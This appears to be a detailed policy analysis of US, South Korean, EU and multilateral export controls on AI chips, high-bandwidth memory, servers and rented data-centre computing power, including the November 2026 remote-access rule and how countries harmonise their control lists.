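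Finished HBM stacks, by contrast, are not listed separately on the Wassenaar lists that South Korea follows. Korean officials can require a permit for unlisted goods that might end up in weapons, but this would rarely apply to memory for a commercial AI chip. The licence requirement for China seems to come from American law. When BIS announced the control, South Korea's trade ministry said that Korean-made HBM came under the US foreign direct product rule and would need approval from the US Commerce Department, according to KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu* (2024). Tom's Hardware mentions South Korean controls as well as American ones, but does not name a Korean provision that covers HBM.

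The large manufacturers have strong reasons to comply anyway. SBS quotes SK hynix as saying it follows both American and Korean rules and has supplied nothing to Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020. Korean customs officers are responsible for catching small traders. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by May 2026 these officers had found trade violations worth about $560 million, more than in the whole of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips, that exporters had sent without permission or under false declarations. The figure does not show how much of this was HBM.

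If South Korea added HBM to its own control list, those officers would have a Korean offence to enforce, and the control would stay in force even if Washington changed its policy. The entry would also have to cover packaged memory to avoid the gap in the American control. Two governments could together control almost all the world's HBM, so few other additions to an allied control list would cover so much of a market with so little negotiation.

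### How far China has got

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula described CXMT as making second-generation HBM, which Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was reportedly skipping a generation and aimed to be three to four years behind the leaders. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, CXMT had begun risk production (an early run before full approval) of HBM3E and expected to mass-produce it by the end of the year. SK hynix started mass production of HBM3E in March 2024, so the gap would be less than three years if CXMT kept to that schedule. But reports still describe a low yield, with many stacks failing, and SBS calls China's total output very small.

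Forecasts of that output are rough. Grunewald and Akula's best guess for 2026 was about 7 million "dies", mostly HBM3, enough for around 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. They assume that each chip uses eight stacks and that 70% of the packaged chips work. The 600,000 figure follows only if each "die" is a whole stack. If they meant individual memory dies, with eight or more to a stack, the total would be well under 100,000 chips.

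Stockpiles have probably mattered more so far. BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until 31 December. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before the control took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already stored. Grunewald and Akula calculate that these 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, assuming no packaging failures. At the 70% yield they use elsewhere, the total would be about 1.1 million chips. The stockpile was nearly twice what they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, even if each "die" in their forecast is a whole stack.

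The stockpile may be running down. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack cost several hundred dollars in China a year ago and about $4,000 in November 2026. At that price, the six to eight stacks in an AI chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, due in early 2027. One broker's prices are weak evidence by themselves, but together with Huawei's request they suggest that the control is limiting Chinese chip production.

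### The memory shortage

Memory is scarce everywhere, which makes those prices harder to interpret. Manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, and Grunewald and Akula report an estimated 50% rise in memory costs in the last quarter of 2025. CSIS reports a further rise of about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, with data centres expected to account for 70% of the year's demand for memory chips. Many in the industry expect the shortage to last into the 2030s, although forecasts that far ahead have a poor record in an industry prone to booms and gluts.

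The shortage also affects licences for finished chips. Under the January 2026 policy for H200-class processors, exporters must certify that sales to China will not cause a shortage in the United States. The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says* reported that month on a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee. He argued that American customers could have used any HBM3E that goes into chips bound for China. Nvidia replied that it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting other customers. If officials accept Moolenaar's argument, the certification requirement could block most sales while memory is short.

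BIS presumes it will deny a licence to a Chinese company that wants to buy six loose HBM3E stacks, but will consider an application for an H200 with six of them attached. This makes some sense if the aim is to hold back Huawei's chips while selling American ones, as Grunewald and Akula suggest, but less if it is to limit how much AI computing China has.

During the shortage, export controls would lose South Korea fewer sales, since Samsung and SK hynix can sell everything they make elsewhere. Industry would therefore probably oppose adding HBM to South Korea's control list less now than after the shortage ends. The shortage also makes diversion more profitable.

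### Why the data-centre rule leaves out loose memory

BIS's November 2026 end-use control on data centres covers items in 3A090 "other than 3A090.c", as National Law Review notes, so it does not cover HBM shipped separately.

This division is mostly sensible. A data centre cannot use a loose stack until a packaging plant has joined it to a processor, and the data-centre rule applies to the finished chip if it is powerful enough. The rule also measures computing power in TPP, which memory does not have. The 2024 rule already requires a licence if the buyer of the loose stacks is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

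Memory-expansion units could change this. If BIS classified Penguin's unit as 3A090.c, a data centre could add hundreds of gigabytes of HBM for a Chinese customer without coming under the new control or adding to its TPP. The risk is small for now, because Penguin does not plan to send samples to customers until the second half of 2027 and Nvidia's current AI chips cannot use the unit directly. A more immediate problem is processors like the H20, which 3A090 does not cover despite their fast memory. A limit on the memory bandwidth of finished chips would address them, but adding loose HBM to the data-centre rule would not.

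## Servers, data centres and rented computing power

Data centres mostly buy AI chips already mounted in servers, and many of their customers rent the chips' computing power. BIS controls the servers in much the same way as the chips inside them. Renting was harder to control because no hardware crosses a border when a Chinese company logs in to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS set no general limit on renting until November 2026.

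### What counts as data-centre equipment

US export law has no general category for data-centre equipment. The main entry is 4A090, which covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain 3A090 chips. A server with eight H100s falls under 4A090 regardless of its other components.

The same server might also fit an older entry. Most servers encrypt data, for example, and the entries for encryption products have easier licensing terms. BIS therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to the older entries. These paragraphs cover products that also meet the AI-chip criteria and subject them to the AI-chip rules. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists these paragraphs for electronic components (3A001.z), computers and related systems (4A003.z to 4A005.z), and information-security products and software (5A002.z, 5A004.z, 5A992.z, 5D002.z and 5D992.z).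 A country that copied only 3A090 and 4A090 might leave some servers under its more lenient encryption rules.

### Networking, cooling and power

Few other parts of a data centre need a licence because of what they are. The Wassenaar lists include equipment designed to combine the performance of separate computers over links faster than 2 gigabytes a second, and the American and EU lists repeat the entry. But a note excludes network adapters and passive connections such as cables. Ordinary switches and optical modules mostly fall under an American telecommunications entry that requires a licence for only a few destinations. Cooling systems and transformers are generally not listed.

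Whether ordinary data-centre equipment needs an American export licence can depend on the destination or the buyer. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to send Russia almost any machinery or electrical goods, including switches, chillers and transformers. Most Entity List entries also require a licence for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An unlisted Chinese company can usually buy an American chiller for its data centre without a licence.

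The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acknowledged that data centres need goods on the Commerce Control List besides chips. In 2024 its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created an advance approval for trusted data centres, covering any item on the list "necessary for a data center". The approval made these goods easier to export but did not add any to the list. BIS abolished it in November 2026.

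Networking equipment is the best candidate for a wider control. Large training clusters depend on fast connections between chips, and a few companies, notably Nvidia and Broadcom, lead in the fastest switches. A control on switches could also slow clusters built from Chinese processors, which the chip control, 3A090, cannot do. Optical modules are a poor candidate because Chinese manufacturers such as Innolight are among the largest suppliers and sell to American data centres. China also makes its own cooling and power equipment, so a control on these goods would do little to limit Chinese AI, while hospitals, banks and ordinary cloud providers would need licences for the same products. There is also no technical measure, like TPP for chips, that would distinguish an AI data centre's chiller from a bank's.

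A narrow control on switches that join AI processors directly, such as Nvidia's NVLink switches, would be easier to defend, since ordinary data centres have little use for them. Nvidia mostly sells these switches in racks that already need a licence for export to restricted countries, so a separate control would add little for now. Power equipment may be more useful as evidence. A building's electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how many chips it can run, and The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use.

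### The limit on rented computing power

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

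Earlier rules already required a licence to supply AI chips to companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever they operated. BIS confirmed this in June 2026 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that data centres in Southeast Asia could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in this way until the new rule, although BIS now disputes part of that.

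Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that AI chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in restricted countries. The requirement applies in every foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the only stated exclusion is for systems that recommend products or content. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies, so an Amazon data centre in Germany is subject to the same limit as a German competitor's.

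An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them and stay under the limit, with a total TPP of 11,984,824. One more would take the total over it, to 12,000,656. The table gives the same conversion for other Nvidia chips, with approximate figures for the B200 and B300.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
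| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 |

The limit falls between 94 and 95 servers of eight H100s each. At Nvidia's published maximum power, 95 of these servers draw just under one megawatt, while large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Nvidia also sells its newest chips in racks of 72, and four racks of B300s would exceed the limit. 3A090 does not cover the H20, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s without reaching the limit.

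### Whose computing power counts

If a data centre in Norway rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, each company gets about 1.6 million TPP and all ten together get 15.8 million. The supplier needs a licence only if BIS adds the customers together, and law firms describe this part of the rule differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power "per customer group", which suggests a separate limit for each company and its affiliates. National Law Review also uses the singular, describing access provided "to or for a company". But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) uses the plural, and WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access received by "companies" within the rule's scope. The singular wording slightly favours a separate limit for each customer but does not settle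 the question. An operator with several Chinese customers would be safer adding their computing power together until BIS clarifies the rule.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between its own sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. The link can be physical or digital. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites therefore has access to 12.7 million TPP. If the sites belong to unrelated operators and share nothing, each provides 6.3 million and neither operator needs a licence under this control. A developer could use this gap to rent several modest clusters, although training one model across them would be slower. If the developer connected the clusters itself, they would arguably become linked, but the operators might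 never find out.

The limit also counts computing power that reaches a restricted-country company through somebody else. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this includes computing power provided to a customer that trains models for such a company or supplies models to it. So a data-centre operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up may need to know whether the start-up supplies its model to a Chinese bank. It is less clear how much of the start-up's computing power counts if the bank is one of several hundred clients. Suppliers have to obtain information about how the data-centre operator checks its customers. If the operator refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

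### Changes of use and existing customers

A data centre might buy chips to serve a German carmaker and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever owns or operates the hardware at the time must get the licence, even if they played no part in importing it. Katten says a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use may require one.

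Operators that already provided this much computing power to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS may not decide every case in time. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists what happens to operators still waiting on that date among the rule's open questions. BIS threatens those without a licence with "future export restrictions", which could leave them unable to buy new chips.

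The 90-day provision applies to data centres that provide a "significant" amount of computing power, a term BIS does not define. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP. For hardware already in transit on 19 November, suppliers had 30 days to complete delivery under the old rules.

### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient will do with them. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without this licence, but it would still come under the data-centre control if it rented more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a Chinese customer.

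According to Legal 500, the change brings the number of countries that generally need a licence from about 40 to 45. A&O Shearman sets out the review policies for the different groups:

| Destination | Licence for AI chips and servers | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Most close allies | Generally none, unless another control applies | – |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:4, other than close allies | Required | Presumption of approval |
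| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Restricted countries | Required | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review of some less powerful chips for China and Macau |

A Singaporean operator now faces a less favourable policy than one in Kazakhstan, which is in Country Group D:1. BIS cites the risk of diversion, and Singapore and Malaysia do handle far more AI chips than Kazakhstan. But the formal policy is no longer a good guide to how closely a country works with Washington.

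A July 2026 rule gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) separate, more favourable terms. According to Legal 500, no licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on a BIS list of approved companies (Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR). In other cases, licence applications have a presumption of approval. An approved Emirati company is still subject to the data-centre control, so it could not freely rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer.

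BIS can add countries to the group of five. It also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) lists possible responses, including restrictions on imports from their countries, barriers to exports of other semiconductors and a lower status in the American control system.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

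In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The terms of its worldwide licence requirement depended on three tiers of countries. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes them as follows:

- Buyers in 18 allied countries could import unlimited quantities, unless they had their headquarters in a restricted country.
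- For 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS would presume denial.
- Every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP, which could double if its government made security commitments to the United States.

The default allocation equals about 49,900 H100s for a whole country. The third tier included Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, but also Poland and Switzerland. Data-centre companies could apply for advance approval, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that this approval limited how they could spread their computing power between countries. The rule also controlled some advanced AI models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. BIS dropped that control too.

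The Diffusion Rule mainly limited how many chips a country could import, while the new rule limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to certain companies. A Polish research institute can now import any number of H100s without a licence, provided it does not serve a large Chinese customer. A Malaysian-owned institute needs a licence for even one, although the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have exempted small orders.

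Country allocations would have been easier to check, because officials could have added up shipments, but they would also have restricted a lot of ordinary computing in countries with no particular diversion problem. The data-centre control does not restrict most buyers in those countries, but it depends on suppliers and operators identifying their customers' customers.

### Does BIS have the authority?

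BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that export controls did not cover the service they sold. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, it reasoned that such a provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend that power to remote access, and WilmerHale infers from this support that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026.

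The agency had already begun to restrict remote access less directly. In May 2025 it warned that supplying AI chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use. Its January 2026 policy for H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register, required buyers in China to screen out unauthorised remote users. The first measure relied on an existing end-use control and the second on a licence condition, whereas under the November rule the amount of computing power rented can by itself trigger a licence requirement.

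The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is most convincing for new shipments, because export law has long allowed officials to ask what a buyer will do with an item, and a supplier may well know that a Chinese company will rent most of a new data centre. The EAR also define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so a transfer can occur without the item moving.

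The argument is weaker for chips already installed. If an operator replaces a German tenant with a Chinese one, the same chips keep doing much the same calculations. If the new tenant counts as a new end user, it is hard to see why the 2009 guidance was right about ordinary cloud computing. The argument for the licence for existing services seems weakest. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition that licence would lift for an operator.

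BIS also claims that an older control, section 744.23, already applied to some rented computing power. That control covers shipments made "for" a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying this includes hardware for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Companies that relied on the 2009 guidance may dispute that they did anything wrong, and Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer before reporting.

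The courts may not settle the question soon. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. An operator could make the same argument to contest a penalty, but few would want to risk their supply of Nvidia chips on the result. Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing the bill.

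### How governments and operators have reacted

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, consulting companies and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. The Straits Times expects a two-tier market there, in which local operators need licences and American cloud companies do not. It says the rule is aimed at companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Both countries are investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore's home ministry has complained that it has received little help from the United States.

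Brazilian companies raised a similar objection. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) quotes ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, warning of unequal competition between Brazilian firms and American subsidiaries. The government set up a task force to assess the effects. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, the government had not ruled out negotiating over the rule or contesting it, but officials were not especially worried. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, notes that the licence requirement could affect a supercomputer the government plans to buy.

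Malaysia probably has the most to lose. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Even if AI chips use only a fraction of that half, they probably provide many times the computing power that a single data centre can offer under the new limit. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers, but a large data centre would exceed 12 million TPP long before it reached that share. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

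Malaysian ministers have promised to comply. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani sought clarification from Washington. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government will notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially receives the requirements. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effects, saying in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the country's large cloud operators are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves.

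His account is hard to reconcile with the industry estimate, and the government could not say which was closer to the truth. Malaysia had never required data centres to disclose their customers, and a week after the rule took effect Johari's ministry still had no details of the customers based in China. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Others rent out only space, power and cooling for a tenant's own servers, and may not know who uses the chips.

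## What it means for countries' controls to match

People use "harmonisation" for four different arrangements: countries adopt identical lists of goods, their different rules have the same practical effect, one country accepts another's licences, or companies in one country have to follow another country's rules. Malaysian data centres, for example, now have to follow an American limit on rented computing power that is not in Malaysian law. Because the word has several meanings, two governments can claim that their controls match while a Chinese buyer still gets from one country what the other refused.

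| Arrangement | What governments must agree | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical lists | The wording of each entry | Negotiators settle the text; each government enacts it and issues its own licences | One member blocks a new entry, or countries license the same goods differently |
| Same practical effect | The result, such as keeping a type of chip from certain buyers | Each government writes its own rules, and somebody judges the results | Nobody has the licensing data to compare results |
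| Mutual recognition of licences | Which goods and companies qualify, and how carefully each authority checks | Whichever authority handles the application | Exporters apply to the most lenient authority |
| One state's law applied abroad | Nothing | The state that claims jurisdiction | Foreign companies can do without its supplies, or their governments will not help with enforcement |

The easiest way for countries to have identical control lists is for one to copy another's. Norway is outside the EU but reproduces the EU's list in its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains, so when the EU adds an item, Norway normally does too.

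Mutual recognition exists within the EU, where a licence from one member state is valid at every external border. A Dutch exporter with a Dutch licence can ship through Hamburg without asking the German authorities. The nearest recent examples elsewhere concern arms. In September 2026 Britain introduced an open licence for "de minimis" exports under an agreement on defence export controls, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). It simplifies licensing for close partners that already work together on weapons. Letting a partner decide whether AI chips may go to China would be a much bigger step.

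China, like the United States, applies its export law abroad. In July 2026 it put 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, on its control list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that organisations and individuals outside China are also barred from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to these entities. A Japanese trader that resells such items to Rheinmetall could now break Chinese law without breaking Japanese or German law. As more states apply their export laws abroad, companies will more often face conflicting orders.

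### The layers of a control

Export controls have several layers, and two countries' controls can match in one layer but differ in another. The EU's latest list, in force since 20 November 2026, adopts much of the American chip definition. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU now measures chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, as BIS does.

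| Layer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Item | AI chips, loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM), computers containing the chips | AI chips, computers and assemblies containing them, masks for making them |
| Threshold | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; a lower tier below that | TPP of 6,000, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 if designed for data centres |
| Destination | About 45 countries, and restricted-country companies anywhere | Every country outside the EU, with a standing authorisation for close partners |
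| Licensing policy | Published presumptions for each group of countries | Each member state's authority decides |
| End-use clause | Includes data centres that serve restricted-country companies | Mainly weapons of mass destruction, and military use in embargoed countries |
| Enforcement | BIS, including against foreign companies | National authorities in 27 countries |

The American and EU thresholds treat some products differently, though they look close. The American entry covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, because its TPP of about 5,300 exceeds 4,800. The EU entry does not, because the card's TPP is below 6,000 and the EU's density test covers only chips designed for data centres. Both entries cover the H100, but an American company can generally send one to South Korea without a licence, while a Dutch company would generally need a licence. This is because the EU's standing authorisation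 covers Japan, Britain and the United States but not South Korea.

Licensing policy can outweigh all these differences. A country with a low threshold that approves most applications may let China obtain more computing power than a country with a high threshold that refuses nearly all of them. The same entry can also have different effects depending on the destination. National Law Review notes that the EU's sanctions on Russia refer to the dual-use list, so adding an item to that list bans its export to Russia outright, while an exporter to China can still apply for a licence.

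American policy is not always the strictest. Even if an ally's control list were identical to the American one, the ally would be stricter if it refused every application to send H200-class chips to China, because the United States now considers some of them case by case. Governments that want to match their controls therefore have to agree on whether American policy is a minimum or a target, and on what happens when it changes.

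### One list, two answers

Suppose countries A and B both list the H100 and both require a licence to export it to China. A Chinese robotics company asks an exporter in A for 500 H100s, with an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 7.9 million. A's officials refuse the licence because they suspect the company has military links. The company then asks an exporter in B, and B's officials approve the licence because they have less intelligence about the company or weigh the same intelligence differently.

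The company gets its chips even though the two lists are identical. A's refusal has achieved little, and its own exporter has lost a sale. If A and B recognised each other's approvals, the result would be worse from A's point of view, because the company could use B's licence to buy from A as well. If they recognised each other's refusals, B would have to turn the company down. That would close the gap but give the more cautious government control over the other's trade.

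If country A were the United States, it could use the foreign direct product rule to require an American licence for exports from country B too. B's exporter would probably obey if it depended on American supplies.

Comparing lists cannot reveal this problem, which depends on whether B learns of A's refusal before deciding and on what B must then do. The main international arrangements differ on this point.

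| Arrangement | Who decides the list | Who decides B's sale | Effect of A's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, until 1994 | Members by consensus | For the most sensitive goods, all members | A could block the sale |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members by consensus | B | B may approve, then notifies the other members |
| EU dual-use regulation | Commission, within commitments accepted by member states | B | B must consult A first, but may still approve |
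| US foreign direct product rule | BIS | BIS as well as B | If A is the United States, B's exporter may not ship |

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) came closest to a common licensing policy. The United States and its main allies used it during the Cold War to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Members decided by consensus which goods to control. For the most sensitive goods, a government could approve an export only if all the other members agreed to an exception, so any one of them could block the sale.

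CoCom's controls still had gaps. It had no treaty, and members carried out its decisions through their own laws and customs services. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The company told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model, so the other members had no chance to object. The list and the licensing policy were both strict, but the control failed in enforcement.

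CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their restrictions in the meantime, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They closed CoCom in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed in December 1995, brought in more countries, including Russia, and dropped CoCom's joint decisions on exports. Its founding text makes each decision to approve or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

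Members do still exchange information. According to the Arms Control Association, if country B approves a sale "essentially identical" to one that A refused within the past three years, members ask B to notify the secretariat within 60 days. B does not have to refuse the sale. The notice comes too late to affect that sale, and the 500 chips may already be running in China by the time A hears about it. But A can still complain, and other governments can see which countries are undercutting others.

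Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still need consensus to change its control lists, so any one of them can block a proposal. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, says that a Russian veto prevented several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on the same items themselves. Members continue to make routine changes. In the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the Japanese chair reported changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others. The chair's summary of that year's list changes mentions neither AI chips nor chipmaking tools. The next plenary is scheduled for December 2026, with South Korea as chair.

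WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) relays an account of talks between American and allied officials about a "Wassenaar minus one", which would leave Russia out. That would remove one veto but leave 41, and each country would still have discretion over licences. The United States may also be less able to negotiate such a body than it once was. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

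### The EU's common list and national additions

The EU's common control list is binding law in every member state, unlike Wassenaar's. The European Commission updates the list, and the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, which either can extend by two more. But national authorities still issue the licences. If another member state has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, the authority must consult that state first. The authority can still approve the sale, provided it explains its decision to the other member states.

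Article 17 of the dual-use regulation requires the EU control list to conform to international commitments, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledges in its explanation of that year's update. For years this meant, in practice, that a Russian veto at Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU list. In January 2024 the Commission proposed that member states commit among themselves to control the blocked items, and that it treat this commitment as sufficient under Article 17.

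Member states accepted the first such commitments on 23 May 2025. The update published that November contained a separate "500 series" of EU-only entries, which included chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Member states accepted further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting update added the density test for less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking equipment. Before that second update took effect, the EU's chip entry did not cover the Nvidia A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, although BIS had controlled it since 2022.

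This is a broad reading of Article 17, since the commitments came from outside the regimes' consensus decisions. It has worked so far because the member states wanted it to. It is also slow. Each update took roughly six or seven months from the commitments to entry into force, whereas BIS can change its rules within days, so the United States and the EU would have trouble changing a common threshold on the same day.

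Article 9 also lets a member state control items that are not on the common list, and Article 10 lets other members require a licence for items on that state's national list. If the Netherlands lists a chipmaking tool under Article 9, Germany may require a licence for the same tool but does not have to. The Commission published its latest compilation of national lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The regulation also covers brokering, technical assistance and transit, and the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) gathers further national measures under it. Two member states can therefore share the same common list and still differ on whether a local broker needs permission to arrange a sale abroad.

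The Netherlands and Japan appear able to impose controls on items outside the Wassenaar lists, although CSIS argues that they cannot. In 2023, the Netherlands introduced a national licence requirement for some lithography machines, and Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own list. Both governments may still prefer to act with others.

### Parallel lists and the American exception

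Since 2024 a group of like-minded countries has bypassed the Russian veto by adding much the same items to their national lists at about the same time. Britain, the latest to announce additions, proposed new controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing in October 2026 and expected them to take effect in early December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes the controls as part of Britain's "wider international commitments".

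No treaty, secretariat or voting rule keeps these lists aligned, so countries can start them quickly and no outsider can veto them. But the lists can also diverge, as the American and EU thresholds show, and nobody is responsible for noticing when they do.

BIS created an incentive for other countries to match its controls in September 2024, when it added its own controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies. A licence exception called Implemented Export Controls lets exporters send a listed item without applying for a licence if the destination has implemented an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items, and a country might qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool.

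The reasoning is that the destination can be trusted with the item because it would block the item's export to China. Eligibility by item is sensible because a country can benefit without copying the whole American list. But the exception mostly covers goods going to allies. It does not settle who should license an ally's own exports to China, which BIS addressed three months later.

### How the chipmaking-tool exemption works

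In December 2024 BIS introduced two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. One covers certain advanced tools bound for any restricted country, and the other covers a wider range of tools bound for Entity List companies that BIS marks with a "footnote 5". Under both rules, a foreign-made tool can fall under American law because it contains a single integrated circuit made with American equipment. BIS tells exporters to assume that any circuit was made with such equipment unless they can establish otherwise. Without exemptions, these rules would have covered much of what Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sell to China.

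The rule for restricted countries exempts a foreign exporter in either of two cases:

- The exporter is in one of 33 countries that BIS names in a supplement to its regulations.
- The exporter is in any other country that has implemented equivalent controls on the same tools.

Neither exemption applies if the exporter or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. ASML can therefore ship a machine from the Netherlands to China without an American licence under this rule, though it still needs any licence Dutch law requires. A Chinese-owned toolmaker in the Netherlands would need the American licence as well.

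The footnote 5 rule makes finer distinctions. It generally exempts exports from the 33 named countries. From South Korea, an exporter needs a licence only for tools in one new entry, 3B993, and only if South Korea lacks equivalent controls on them. From Singapore, a Dutch-owned company needs a licence for 3B993 tools, while a Singaporean-owned one needs a licence for most kinds of chipmaking equipment.

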